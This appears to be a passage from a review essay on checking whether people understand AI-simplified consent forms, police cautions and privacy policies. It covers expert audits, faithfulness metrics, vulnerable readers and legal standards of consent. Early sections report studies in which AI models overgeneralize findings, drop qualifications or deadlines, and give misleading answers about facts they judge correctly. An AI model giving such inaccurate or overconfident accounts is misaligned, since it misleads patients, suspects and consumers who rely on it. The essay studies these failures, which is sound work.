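A summary can also mislead by broadening the original claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarized. In one case, the original reported that a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The AI summary omitted the 26-week limit and added a claim about safety, calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with diabetes.

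Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether summaries extended findings about a specific group to people in general, changed the past tense to the present, or turned findings into recommendations. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. In summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3, the share was between 26 and 73 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the request. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Neither did summaries that human experts wrote for a medical journal's news service. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in the experts' summaries of the same articles.

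Some of these changes are harmless. "The drug lowers blood pressure" is broader than "the drug lowered blood pressure" but may well be true, and the researchers did not check whether the broader claims were justified. Because the study concerned research papers, not rights or contracts, it is most relevant to consent forms that describe the evidence for a treatment, where a patient may take "works" to mean "will work for me".

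Users of these models could not protect themselves just by asking for accuracy. A request to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Chen and Wang also tried prompts aimed at the specific losses they had found, but the results barely changed for most models. The Korean rewrites lost detail about risks despite a request to keep all essential information.

### Auditing an explanation before testing readers

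Researchers should therefore check an explanation against its source before they give it to readers. Imagine that a consent form for a medical study includes these sentences:

> You may leave the study at any time, and this will not affect your care. If you ask us in writing within 30 days of leaving, we will destroy your samples. We cannot withdraw results that we have already shared with other researchers.

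A chatbot explains them like this:

> You can leave whenever you want, and your care will stay the same. If you leave, write to us and we'll destroy your samples and withdraw your results.

An expert first lists the points in the source, especially conditions, exceptions, deadlines and consequences, without looking at the explanation. At least two experts then mark each point separately.

| Point in the consent form | Type | In the explanation | Could the error change what a reader does? |
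|---|---|---|---|
| Participants can leave at any time | Right | Kept | |
| Leaving does not affect their care | Consequence | Kept | |
| They must ask in writing to have samples destroyed | Condition | Kept | |
| They must ask within 30 days of leaving | Deadline | Missing | Yes, they may write too late |
| The researchers cannot withdraw shared results | Exception | Contradicted | Yes, they may join because they think they can take everything back |

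The explanation keeps three of five points, or 60%. It should fail the audit even if it kept 48 of 50, because either of its two errors could lead someone to a decision they would regret. A sensible rule is to report coverage but reject any explanation with a serious error.

The experts should also check that the source supports each statement in the explanation, because the list of source points can reveal omissions but not additions such as an invented fee or right of appeal. Added material is not always a fault, since a correct definition may help the reader even if the source doesn't include it.

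At least two experts should check each explanation, because people miss errors. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) had GPT-4 revise British guidelines on injectable medicines. According to Nelson and Wright's commentary *Beyond GPT-4* (2026), at least one of three pharmacists found an omission in 30 of the 153 subsections, but all three found one in only eight. When additions and changes of meaning are also counted, only one of the three noticed the problem in 65% of cases. Some of these may have been false alarms, so reviewers should point to the exact words in both texts. They should settle disagreements by discussion, because a majority vote would discard most of the reported problems.

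When a chatbot writes a new explanation for every user, experts can learn little about its accuracy by auditing just one. If they check 30 explanations and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 10%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked, so they would need to check about 300 explanations and find no serious error to bring it down to 1%.

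### What automatic checks catch and miss

No hospital or court can pay experts to read 300 versions of every form, so researchers often use programs to compare an explanation with its source. Many programs measure how similar the two texts are, which is a poor guide to whether they mean the same thing. Baral tested this on 373 sentences from Quebec laws by making one small change to each that altered its legal effect, such as replacing "must" with "may". A good measure should react strongly to this change. Baral calculated how strongly each one did:

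sensitivity = (score for identical text − score for altered text) / (score for identical text − score for unrelated text)

A widely used similarity measure called BERTScore gave one version of this result:

(1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) ≈ 0.02

Turning a duty into an option lowered the similarity score only 2% as much as replacing the sentence with an unrelated one, a ratio of 0.02. The ratio was below 0.04 for all seven similarity measures of this kind. A program that checks whether each sentence logically follows from the other did far better, at 0.67. An AI model that used the law students' rating scale reached 0.37, but still gave the altered sentences an average of 6.69 out of 10. The logic check may have had an advantage because its training examples contained many similar changes. Baral also did not test how harmless rewording affects its scores.

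Some researchers still treat similarity to the original as proof that a rewrite is faithful. For *Bridging the Health Literacy Gap for Patients With Oral Cancer*, Baczynska, Rehman and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 26 British leaflets. They concluded that the rewrites preserved the content, largely because one measure of overall similarity averaged between 0.94 and 0.97. Baral did not test that measure, but it compares the words in two documents, so changing one "must" in a long leaflet would hardly affect the score. These scores therefore can't establish whether the rewrites are faithful.

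Even when a measure's scores match experts' ratings, they may do so for the wrong reason. Beauchemin and colleagues trained a program, JUDGEBERT, on the law students' ratings, and its scores correlated with them at 0.74. But Baral found that the difference in length between the original and simplified texts correlated with the ratings at 0.64, even though it takes no account of meaning. This may be because omissions, the most common error, make a text shorter.

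Conversely, a program that checks a plain summary only against the original abstract may treat helpful additions as errors. *PLAINQAFACT* (You and Guo, 2025) examined 200 human-written plain summaries of medical research and found that 44% of the sentences added something that was not in the abstract, such as background or a definition. The program presented in the paper also looks up the added facts in medical textbooks.

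AI judges that check one claim at a time are more promising. In *ReLay* (2026), GPT-5.2 checked whether the source supported claims in medical summaries, and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91% of 77 claims. The annotators agreed with each other about as often. But this kind of check covers only the claims in the summary, so a missing deadline can't lower the score. To find omissions, an auditor has to give the judge a list of points from the source and ask whether the summary includes each one.

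High average scores can also hide important errors. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), an AI model scored 103 summaries for faithfulness, and the average was 0.944 out of 1. When the researchers read the 23 summaries that scored below 1, they found mostly subtle errors, including wrong dates and events in the wrong order. A wrong date may lower a summary's score only slightly but cause a patient to miss an appointment.

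Baral recommends using automatic measures to decide which passages experts should read first, not to certify that a text is safe. A program used this way can save time even if it misses some errors, as long as experts also read a random sample of the passages it did not flag.

### Do newer models solve the problem?

Most of the error rates in this section come from models that are now out of date. Nelson and Wright make this objection to the study of medicine guidelines, arguing that newer systems are better at finding omissions, especially when one model writes the text and another checks it, and that research takes years while models change within months. They present no new measurements, but their general point is reasonable. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 and probably misread statutes less often.

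More capable models do not necessarily give more faithful explanations. Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the newer models they tested overgeneralized more than the older ones. They suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable statements, which would teach models to leave out qualifications.

More recently, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) showed that a model can recognize a fact correctly and still give readers a misleading answer about it. The study asked models about 40 research questions that nobody had yet answered. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged that 98% of them were unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. All six leading systems had a gap of at least 30 percentage points between these two rates. Across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge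 more accurately but also to have larger gaps. The questions were about research, so the figures don't apply to leases or consent forms.

The same study supports Nelson and Wright's case for separate checks. Zyskind had each model make its judgment and check the cited papers in separate steps, then built the answer from the results. This raised GPT-6 Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%. A similar system for a court notice could have a model list every deadline and exception, then check that each one appears in the explanation. Experts would still need to audit a sample of the results and repeat the audit when the model changes. Koliou and colleagues recommend recording the model's version because its performance can change between releases.

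## People at higher risk of misunderstanding

Some people understand far less of a text than a study's average suggests. The risk comes from a mismatch between a person, a text and a setting, although researchers often call whole groups vulnerable, such as teenagers or second-language speakers. A Spanish lawyer with little English can easily read a lease in Madrid but may not follow a police caution in Manchester. A tenant who could understand a court notice at home may not understand it in a crowded courthouse ten minutes before a hearing. The text or the setting is often easier to change than the person.

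Most of the evidence concerns police warnings and consent texts written by people rather than by AI. It can show who is likely to struggle with AI explanations, but not how many of them will.

### Young people

Jeffs (2022) surveyed the law on juvenile interrogations across the United States and recommends simpler language for young suspects, with each right presented separately and in writing. Several jurisdictions already use simplified warnings. *Evaluating the effectiveness of simplified Miranda warnings* (2025) reports a test of one such warning with 82 people aged 13 to 17. Half took comprehension tests with the original wording and half with the simplified version, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

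The sample was too small to rule out a useful improvement. With 41 people per group and the usual 80% power,

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / 41) ≈ 0.62 standard deviations.

The study would usually have missed a difference half that size. The larger experiment, with 289 adolescents, found that they better understood a version written for their age group. Simpler wording may therefore help young people somewhat, but it may not solve the problem.

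The 82 young people also imagined being questioned by police, once as an innocent suspect and once as a guilty one, and said whether they would waive their rights. The version of the warning did not predict their choices, but they seem to have chosen before the comprehension tests, so the simplified wording had little chance to influence them. More worryingly, their comprehension scores did not predict their choices either. In a dissertation on the same research, *Original vs. Simplified Miranda Rights*, Baker (2024) suggests giving every young suspect a lawyer instead of relying on better wording.

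Parents may not be able to explain the rights that young people misunderstand. Lively (2022), in *Moving Toward Improving the Delivery of Youth Interrogation Rights*, tested Canadians on 16 points about the rights of young suspects, who may have an adult with them during questioning. On average, 207 adults recalled 54% of the points and 193 people aged 12 to 17 recalled 36%. Both averages include some participants who were given only a silent cartoon or music, with no words about the rights. More than two thirds of the young people did not mention that they could talk to a lawyer for free.

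### Language impairment

About 5% of adults have specific language impairment, a lasting difficulty with language that does not come from a general intellectual disability. They may sound like anyone else in conversation, so a police officer has no obvious reason to slow down. A chatbot that receives one short typed question has even less evidence of the difficulty.

Rost and McGregor compared 17 college students who had this impairment with 17 who did not. On Grisso's paraphrase task, the impaired group averaged 6.3 out of 8 and the others 7.7, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The groups differed more clearly on vocabulary (8.5 points compared with 11.1) and on applying rights to described cases (20.5 out of 30 compared with 25.9). A tester using only the paraphrase task would have had weak evidence of a problem.

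Thirteen of the impaired students (14 according to the paper's discussion) scored below the test's screening cutoff, compared with two of the others. The cutoff is the average score of comparable people in Grisso's research, so many of them must have scored below it too. A low score is a reason to test someone further, but it doesn't prove that they cannot understand their rights.

These students were probably a best case, because all of them had finished high school and gone on to college. But all three tasks required them to answer in their own words. Rost and McGregor did not use Grisso's recognition task, which doesn't require this.

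### People in custody

*A Comparison of Miranda Procedures* (Blackwood, 2009) tested 96 people in a Texas jail, usually within a day of their arrest. Each person paraphrased five versions of the Miranda warning written at different reading levels.

| Flesch-Kincaid grade of the warning | Detainees who understood less than half | Detainees who understood at least 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 14.6% | 43.8% |
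| 6 to 7.9 | 9.4% | 47.9% |
| 8 to 9.9 | 34.5% | 22.9% |
| 10 to 11.9 | 27.1% | 16.7% |
| 12 or above | 39.6% | 8.3% |

These results support readability scores more than the experiments with Navy recruits and Canadian students did. But everyone received the hardest version first and the easiest last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. People also did no better on the easiest version than on the next easiest. Blackwood suggests that very short warnings may leave out details that people need.

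Blackwood also compared 21 detainees whose IQ scores were below 85 with 38 whose scores were above 95. On the version written at a grade 8 to 9.9 reading level, 62% of the lower-scoring group understood less than half, compared with 26% of the higher-scoring group. Most people with IQ scores in the 70s and low 80s do not have an intellectual disability, so rules that protect people with disabilities may not cover them.

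The lower-scoring group reported an average of 11.4 years of education, only about a year less than the others, but they read at a sixth-grade level and the others at an eleventh-grade level. A researcher who records only years of education can easily overlook the people who read worst.

The type of test can also hide poor understanding. In *Measuring Police Caution Comprehension in Adult Offenders*, Chaulk (2013) had 60 Canadian offenders watch videos of two cautions, then recall them and answer true-or-false questions. They got 89% of the true-or-false questions right, but 16 offenders who had not heard the cautions scored 85% on one form of the true-or-false test and 87% on the other.

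Hearing the cautions apparently raised recall from 15% to 30%, but it added only two to four points on the true-or-false test. Similarly, Lively found that young people who were given no wording about their rights recalled only 9.5% of the points but answered 66.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Recall probably underestimates what people know, but a high score on true-or-false or multiple-choice questions is poor evidence that a text has informed them.

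The offenders in Chaulk's study had previously heard a police caution about 16 times on average, and those who had heard it more often understood it no better. Benzaia expects a similar result from a planned study of English and Spanish speakers who have been in prison.

### Second-language speakers and translation

The advanced second-language speakers in *An illusion of understanding* did not realise how badly they had misunderstood their rights. Translation seems the obvious remedy, and software now makes it almost free. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, tested how much it helps. Their participants were Bengali and Sylheti speakers in London who preferred to receive medical information in those languages. They imagined supporting a friend or relative with myeloma, a type of cancer. The most important point for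 them to understand was that the drugs can lengthen and improve a patient's life but cannot cure the disease.

In the first part of the study, 121 people read an easy-read booklet in Bengali. Half read a professional translation, and the others read one produced by Google Translate. An independent assessor, who did not know which translation was which, found 11 errors that seriously changed the meaning in the machine version and one in the professional version. In the machine version, a sentence explaining that the medicine would help to kill as many myeloma cells as possible became an instruction for patients to kill the cells.

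Despite these errors, about as many readers of the machine translation understood the aim of treatment (16.4%) as readers of the professional one (15.0%). The errors may still have mattered, because so few people understood either version that errors could hardly lower the result. To count as understanding, people had to answer two questions correctly. One was a true-or-false question about whether the medicines can cure myeloma completely, and only 44% got it right, no better than guessing.

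One or two weeks later, 91 of the participants took part in a simulated consent meeting with a doctor and an interpreter. Some received the usual English consent form, and others received a form with a professional Bengali translation next to the English. Of those with the bilingual form, 60.0% understood that the treatment was not a cure, compared with 34.8% of those with the English form. The difference was 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20, so the true benefit could be modest or very large.

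People may have benefited from reading the Bengali text themselves. The form may also have helped the interpreters, who could read out the translated medical terms instead of improvising. The study can't separate these effects. Even with both kinds of help, 40% of the group did not understand the aim of treatment.

Machine translation also works better in some languages than in others. Hibbs and colleagues cite a 2025 study of hospital discharge instructions in which machine translations matched professional ones in Spanish but were worse in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Hibbs and colleagues chose Google Translate partly because tools like it then handled Bengali better than large language models. Current models may well make fewer errors, but the booklet results show that even a professional translation can leave most readers confused.

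A chatbot that simplifies and translates a form in one step can make mistakes in both tasks. Someone who knows both languages should therefore compare the result directly with the source text. Using another program to translate it back into English is less reliable, because that program may correct a mistake and so hide it.

### Saying yes out of deference

People may also say they understand because they think it is polite or safe to agree. Eades (2016), in *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use*, describes what linguists call "gratuitous concurrence", the habit of saying yes to a question whether or not one agrees with or understands it. Observers have described it among Aboriginal people in Australia since the mid-1800s, and it is especially common in interviews. Eades treats it as part of a way of using English, not as a lack of ability. Someone may speak English with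 nearly standard grammar and still follow this convention, so an officer may not notice the risk. When nearly everyone says yes, as in the experiment where 95% of people claimed to understand a police caution fully, the answer is weak evidence of understanding.

In *Manning v Wunungmurra*, Judge Woodroffe (2026) considered a recording of police cautioning an Aboriginal woman during a drug search in Australia's Northern Territory. An officer told her that she did not have to talk and that police could use what she said in court. When the officer asked whether she understood, she said yes. The officer then asked whether she had to answer police questions, and she said yes again. The officer corrected her, but was not sure what to say when she asked what would happen if she didn't want to talk.

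The woman may have believed that she had to answer, or she may have agreed because a police officer was asking. The judge saw no sign of the latter, known as gratuitous concurrence, since she had answered no to other questions and asked for clarification. Either way, her first yes did not show that she understood, and one question about what she had to do revealed this in seconds. She also asked what would happen if she stayed silent, which a suspect needs to know.

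A judge thought that a woman's English was good enough for one police caution but found that she had not known her right to silence when another officer cautioned her earlier that day. That officer had not asked her to repeat the caution back. Guidelines from a 1976 case, *R v Anunga*, are meant to prevent such failures, but police do not always follow them or know how to. Eades writes in *Communicating the Right to Silence to Aboriginal Suspects* that the problem has continued for decades even though the guidelines are widely known.

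Questions that offer two options can still produce misleading answers. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *The Need for Special Protection of Aboriginal Suspects* quotes an interpreter of Pitjantjatjara, an Aboriginal language, who explains that speakers asked "Did you or did you not do that" may answer "Yes", meaning "Yes, I did not do it". An open question such as "What can you do if you don't want to answer?" avoids this problem.

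The tester must also give people time to answer. Eades explains that in many Western interviews, people assume that someone who pauses for more than about a second has nothing to say or is inventing an answer. In much Aboriginal conversation, silence is normal and useful. A voice assistant that moves on after a short pause could cut off someone who is about to answer correctly.

People with intellectual disabilities also tend to agree with an examiner, but perhaps for different reasons. According to research that Chaulk reviews, those with mild disabilities are more likely to change their answers depending on whether the interviewer seems friendly. A chatbot that ends its explanation with "Does that make sense?" similarly encourages people to say yes whether or not they understand.

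### Who is missing from studies of AI text

The experiments on AI text described earlier mostly tested people who were likely to do well. In the trial of simplified brain scan reports, more than 80% of participants had a university degree. Google's researchers excluded people whose main language was not English. One of the two studies of Italian discharge letters recruited medical and nursing students. Some of these choices were reasonable, but the results may not apply to a frightened patient who reads poorly.

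Data-quality checks can also remove people at higher risk of misunderstanding. For part of their analysis of medical summaries, Guo and colleagues dropped crowd workers who were unusually fast or slow. This removes people who click through without reading or leave their computer, but may also remove those who need a long time to read a sentence. In research on human-written text, Lively excluded 30 people whose first language was not English and 12 with a learning disability, together 13% of the 312 recruited. This made it easier to isolate the effect of the presentation, but the results can't show whether captions help people who struggle to read them.

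Some results suggest that AI explanations can help people who start at a disadvantage. AI-written stories improved non-native speakers' comprehension of legal concepts, and ChatGPT's radiology consent forms were most helpful to patients with less education. But the Texas jail results show that people with less education don't necessarily read poorly, so a short reading test would be more informative than a question about schooling.

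Tests also often leave out the setting in which people would receive the explanation. Blackwood tested people soon after their arrest, but in a private room, with breaks and no interrogation to face. Hibbs and colleagues point out that real patients face psychological demands that their healthy volunteers did not. Patients also have more reason to pay attention, so researchers can't just subtract a few points from volunteers' scores to account for stress. They could instead test people in a hospital waiting room about a procedure they are not about to have, so that a confusing explanation does no harm.

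### Adapting a test without making it easier

A standard test can underestimate people who know the answer but can't read the question or express themselves well. The tester should change how people receive the text and give their answers, without changing what they have to know. The table applies this to the earlier court notice, which gives a tenant 14 days to reply or ask for more time.

| Difficulty | Fair adaptation | Change that makes the test easier |
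|---|---|---|
| Reading | Play a recording of the text and questions, and allow replays | Emphasize the important deadline in the recording |
| Putting answers into words | Let people point to the last possible day on a calendar | Offer a calendar with only one day marked |
| Keeping track of a long text | Present one rule at a time, with a question after each | Leave out questions that require two rules |
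| Understanding English | Have a professional translate the text and questions, and accept answers in any language | Let the interpreter explain the notice while asking the questions |

**Spoken delivery** needs particular care. In the Texas jail, 56% of detainees who heard the warning written at grade 8 to 9.9 understood less than half of it, compared with 16% of those who read it. Format made little difference for the warnings at grade 6 to 7.9 and grade 10 to 11.9, possibly because one group heard the first, third and fifth versions and read the other two, while the other group did the reverse. If the first group was weaker, its results would exaggerate the effect of listening on the three versions it heard and hide it on the two it read. Averaging the two sets of differences cancels this out and leaves an advantage for reading of about 7 percentage points.

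Reading works better on average but may not suit everyone. Among the detainees in Blackwood's study with average IQ scores, good readers tended to be good listeners too (a correlation of 0.65), but among those with scores below 85 there was almost no relationship (−0.07). The second figure comes from only 21 people with a narrow range of scores. Still, it is a reason to try both formats with a person instead of guessing which one suits them.

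**Pictures** do not necessarily improve understanding. In Lively's experiment, young people recalled 36% of their rights on average whether or not they saw a cartoon. Words made a much larger difference, raising recall from 9.5% with neither captions nor narration to 48% with captions alone. Adding narration to captions made no significant difference. Pictures may be more useful for answering questions, since a person who can't explain a deadline may be able to point to it on a calendar. If the notice arrived on May 3, for example, they should point to May 17.

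Shorter units reduce the load on memory, but people must eventually combine the rules. A tenant may answer separate questions about late replies and asking for more time correctly, yet not know what to do if they are ill on day 13. The tester should therefore keep at least one case that involves both rules, and can read it out as often as the person likes.

**Interpreters** can unintentionally coach people. In the London study, neither the doctors nor the interpreters knew which points the comprehension test covered, so they could not give those points extra attention. Understanding a text through an interpreter also doesn't show that someone can manage without one. Cooke's *Indigenous interpreting issues for courts* reports that some Australian police use an interpreter only for the caution, then continue the interview in English. A patient may also understand a translated consent form but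 not the English instructions for the medicine.

Researchers can check an adapted test by giving both it and the standard test to people who have not seen the text. If this group does better on the adapted test, its questions or pictures probably give away answers. Researchers can also give both tests to people without the difficulty that the adaptation is meant to address. A fair adaptation should help them little, since it removes a barrier they don't face.

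Even a fair test can mislead if researchers report only the average. The table shows invented results for a study in which 80% of participants read well.

| Readers | Right answers with the source text | Right answers with the AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong readers (80% of participants) | 70% | 85% |
| Weak readers (20% of participants) | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone | 66% | 76% |

The explanation raises the average score by ten points but lowers the scores of weak readers, who are the most likely to need help. If half of a court's users read poorly, the average across all its users would rise by only 2.5 points, from 60% to 62.5%.

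Results for small subgroups are unreliable. If 100 people read each text and 20 of them are weak readers, the margin of error for the weak readers' result on a single question is about 22 percentage points. With 200 weak readers, it falls to about 7. Researchers should recruit more weak readers than a random sample would contain, then weight the results when they calculate an average for the whole population.

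Researchers should choose the subgroups before they see the results. If an explanation has no effect on anyone and researchers test ten separate subgroups at the usual 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With two groups of equal size, detecting a difference between their gains from an explanation takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall gain of the same size.

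## How much understanding is enough for consent

A comprehension test can measure how much of a text someone understood, but not whether they understood enough to give up a right, agree to an operation or hand over their data. Legal standards differ. Prosecutors have to show that a suspect understood, although courts may accept weak evidence. Doctors, researchers and companies mostly have to make understanding possible.

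### What the law requires

| Setting | What the person should understand | What the other side has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver of Miranda rights | The rights, and the consequences of giving them up | That the suspect probably did understand |
| Medical treatment (US) | The main risks, benefits and alternatives | That the doctor made a reasonable effort to explain them |
| Research on people (US) | The purpose, the risks and the right to leave | That the consent process helped people understand |
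| Personal data (EU) | Who wants the data, and for what | That the person agreed, after a clear request |

**Miranda rights** formally have the strictest standard. A suspect must have "full awareness" of both the right and the consequences of abandoning it. Prosecutors can't just show that police read the warning and the suspect then talked freely. They must also show that the suspect understood, although they only have to prove that this is more likely than not.

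The US Supreme Court's *Berghuis v. Thompkins* (2010) shows how little evidence of consent can be enough. Detectives questioned Van Thompkins about a fatal shooting for about three hours, and he said almost nothing. Near the end, one of them asked whether he prayed to God to forgive him for the shooting, and he said yes. Prosecutors used the answer at his trial, and he went to prison for life.

Thompkins refused to sign the rights form, and the detective gave conflicting testimony about whether he had said he understood it. The Court still found "more than enough evidence" that he understood it. He had a copy of the warning and time to read it, he could read English, and he had read one of the five rights aloud. The Court ruled five to four that he had given up his right to silence by answering the question.

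His lawyers did not argue that he misunderstood the warning, so the Court did not have to weigh any evidence of confusion. But nothing on the Court's list demonstrates understanding; someone can read a sentence aloud perfectly without knowing what it means.

In a minute or two, police can collect better evidence of understanding than a signature. *Oral Miranda warnings* (DeClue, 2007) describes recordings from two murder investigations. In one, a detective rushed through the rights with a 16-year-old boy, called the form "merely a waiver" and showed him where to sign. The prosecutor later treated the signature as proof that the boy had understood.

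In the other, a detective asked a 17-year-old girl what the right to silence meant. She answered, "I'm not s'pose to say anything", which describes a duty rather than a right. The detective then asked whether she was not supposed to talk or didn't have to, and she chose the correct option. An open question would have produced stronger evidence that she understood, because this one included the correct answer.

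Consent to **medical treatment** requires less proof of understanding. In the influential case *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US federal appeals court held that doctors fulfil their duty by making a reasonable effort to convey enough information, even if the patient does not fully grasp it. The rules vary between states and countries, but the main legal question is usually what the doctor disclosed.

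Research rules set a higher standard. According to *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026), the main ethical and legal frameworks all require informed consent so that participants understand the study. The frameworks differ in the evidence of understanding they require. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind the American rules, makes researchers responsible for checking that people have understood, and suggests an oral or written test in some cases. The Common Rule, the binding US regulation, requires researchers to present key information in a way that "facilitates comprehension" but does not require a test.

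**European data protection law** requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), that consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Ma and colleagues point out that the duty to demonstrate consent mainly concerns the act of consenting, not checking that the person understood particular terms. A company can usually meet it with a record of what it showed the person and when they clicked. American companies often need even less. Solove (2024) explains in *Murky Consent* that they typically post a privacy notice and treat people as consenting if they keep using the service or don't opt out.

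### The case for proving that people understood

Consent makes lawful what would otherwise be unlawful. Solove calls this effect "moral magic", a phrase he borrows from the legal scholar Heidi Hurd. Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, argue that consent should have this effect only if the person really intended to agree and understood what they were agreeing to. Almost nobody reads or understands privacy policies, so on this view most online consent is a legal fiction.

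Their remedy is a standard called demonstrably informed consent. Whoever writes the terms and designs the consent screen would have to produce reliable evidence that each person understood the consequential terms. A company could no longer rely on a click as evidence, though it would not have to test people on every clause.

Proponents put this burden on the company because it chooses the wording, controls the screen and profits from the agreement. *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design* (Frischmann and Vardi, 2025) argues for the same standard in online contracts. In a 2026 review for the law journal Jotwell, Nancy Kim describes this as replacing the customer's duty to read with a company's duty to teach. Companies now add terms simply because they can. If they had to teach each important term, every addition would take more work, and they might drop some.

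Frischmann and Rajtmajer reply to doubts about cost by pointing out that companies already quiz their own staff in online ethics courses. This shows that companies can afford quizzes, though these quizzes may prove little about what people understand.

Other scholars would rely less on consent. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) argues in *Informed Consent* that policymakers rely on it too heavily to protect privacy, and some scholars want to replace it with rules about what companies may do with data. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring proof of understanding for some terms and banning the most harmful ones, which would also protect people who would fail any quiz.

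### A privacy policy with a quiz

Frischmann and Rajtmajer also worked on the experiment by Ma and colleagues, which tested the idea on 293 American parents of children aged three to eight. The parents imagined that their child wanted to use a learning app called KidsZone. Everyone had to scroll through the same privacy policy of more than a thousand words, but the researchers randomly assigned them to one of six designs. The parents then answered six multiple-choice questions without looking back. To meet the 80% comprehension threshold, they had to get at least five right.

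| Design | Parents | Passed at first attempt | Median time on policy | Found the time a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46 | 17.4% | 10 seconds | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 47 | 19.1% | 8 seconds | 19.1% |
| Highlighting and plain-language explanations* | 48 | 20.8% | 39 seconds | 40.8% |
| Plain text, then a timed slide recap* | 48 | 41.7% | 70 seconds | 31.2% |
| Highlighting, in six timed sections | 49 | 30.6% | 55 seconds | 24.5% |
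| Highlighting and explanations, in six timed sections* | 55 | 14.5% | 51 seconds | 43.6% |

*Parents who failed had to review the material and take the quiz again.

The slide recap had the best result, but most parents who saw it still failed at first. No design did significantly better than plain text after correction for the number of comparisons. The only reliable difference was between the slide recap and the timed sections with explanations. The recap may well help, since 41.7% is far above 17.4%, but the groups had fewer than 50 people each, which is too few to be sure.

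Adding more help did not reliably improve results. The timed sections with explanations combined features from several other designs but had the lowest first-attempt pass rate. The recap group saw the key terms twice, so repetition may explain its higher score better than the slides or the timer do.

Parents who saw the plain text answered 52% of the questions correctly on average, compared with about 24% for random guessing. Nobody can read a thousand words in ten seconds, so they must have relied largely on what they already knew or could work out from the answer options. A comparison group that took the quiz without seeing the policy would have shown how much parents learned from each design.

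In the three designs with a second attempt, 113 parents retook the quiz and 75 of them (66.4%) improved, but only 29 reached the threshold, and some of the improvement was probably due to chance. The timed sections with explanations had the highest pass rate among retakers (34.0%), so a design with poor first-attempt results may still be useful for a second look.

In the other three designs, parents could consent whatever their score. Of the 110 who scored below the threshold, 107 (97.3%) consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. A company that recorded only consent clicks could not have told the two groups apart.

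This result shows that agreement is no evidence of understanding. Confidence is no evidence of it either, since 85.4% of all parents said afterwards that they understood the policy, but only about a third had passed, even counting second attempts. The result doesn't show that the parents who failed would have refused if they had understood the policy, because nearly all of those who passed agreed to it too. The decision was also imaginary, and most of the policy was fairly ordinary.

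### Burden, exclusion and learning for the test

The objection about **burden** is that a quiz would give people more work, even if the company had the legal duty to prove understanding. Corren (2023) argues in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* that consent already shifts work from companies to individuals, who have to gather information, make decisions and live with the results. Passing the quiz could also count against customers who later say that a term took them by surprise.

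In every design tested in the experiment, parents spent longer on the quiz than on the policy. With the timed sections and explanations, the typical parent spent 138 seconds on the policy and quiz together, not counting retakes. Doing this once a week would take about two hours a year, and many people get consent requests far more often. The burden would be acceptable only if companies asked for consent much less often or the law required quizzes only for important decisions.

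The study may also underestimate how much people dislike such screens. Of the 1,207 people who started it, 914 did not finish. Most left near the beginning, so the quiz can't have driven them all away, but people with the least patience for it may be missing from the results.

Exclusion is a more serious problem. In the three designs that allowed a second attempt, 84 of 151 parents (56%) failed twice and so could not consent. Across the whole study, 11.8% of people with a high school education or less passed on the first attempt, compared with 32.1% of those with graduate degrees. The study was too small for firm conclusions about education, but a strict pass requirement could shut out the people who already have the most trouble with official texts.

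How much the pass mark matters depends on what happens to someone who fails. A suspect who can't explain the right to silence should keep it, so failing protects them. A parent who fails a privacy quiz could still use the app if the company collected only the data the app needs to run. But a patient who fails a quiz about an operation may need that operation, so they should get a better explanation, an interpreter or a conversation with the doctor rather than be refused treatment.

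Critics can also object that people will engage in shallow learning, memorizing just enough to pass. The experiment offers some support for this. Parents saw which answers they got wrong before they retook the same quiz. On a question with four options, guessing again after ruling out the first answer gives a 33% chance of being right. Retakers corrected between 45% and 52% of their wrong answers, depending on the design, so guessing could account for much of the improvement. They also changed at least a fifth of their right answers to wrong ones, which suggests that many of those right answers had been guesses.

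The designs already prepared people for the specific quiz questions, since the highlighted passages contained the answers and each recap slide gave a question and answer about one key term. New questions on the second attempt would make memorizing less useful, especially if they described a case. For example, a question could describe a parent who wants to sue KidsZone, and people would have to predict what will happen instead of answering the same question about how the company resolves disputes.

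### Choosing a threshold

Ma and colleagues describe their 80% threshold as a working criterion for the study, not a legal standard. With six questions, passing meant getting at least five right (83%), because four is only 67%. The same two designs had the highest pass rates when the researchers lowered the threshold to four, but not when they required all six. So a company could change which design looks best by moving the threshold.

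A short quiz also misjudges many individuals. Suppose a parent has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, and the chances are independent. The probability of getting at least five out of six is

6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 + 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.66.

This parent would fail about one time in three, while a parent with only a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would pass about one time in nine.

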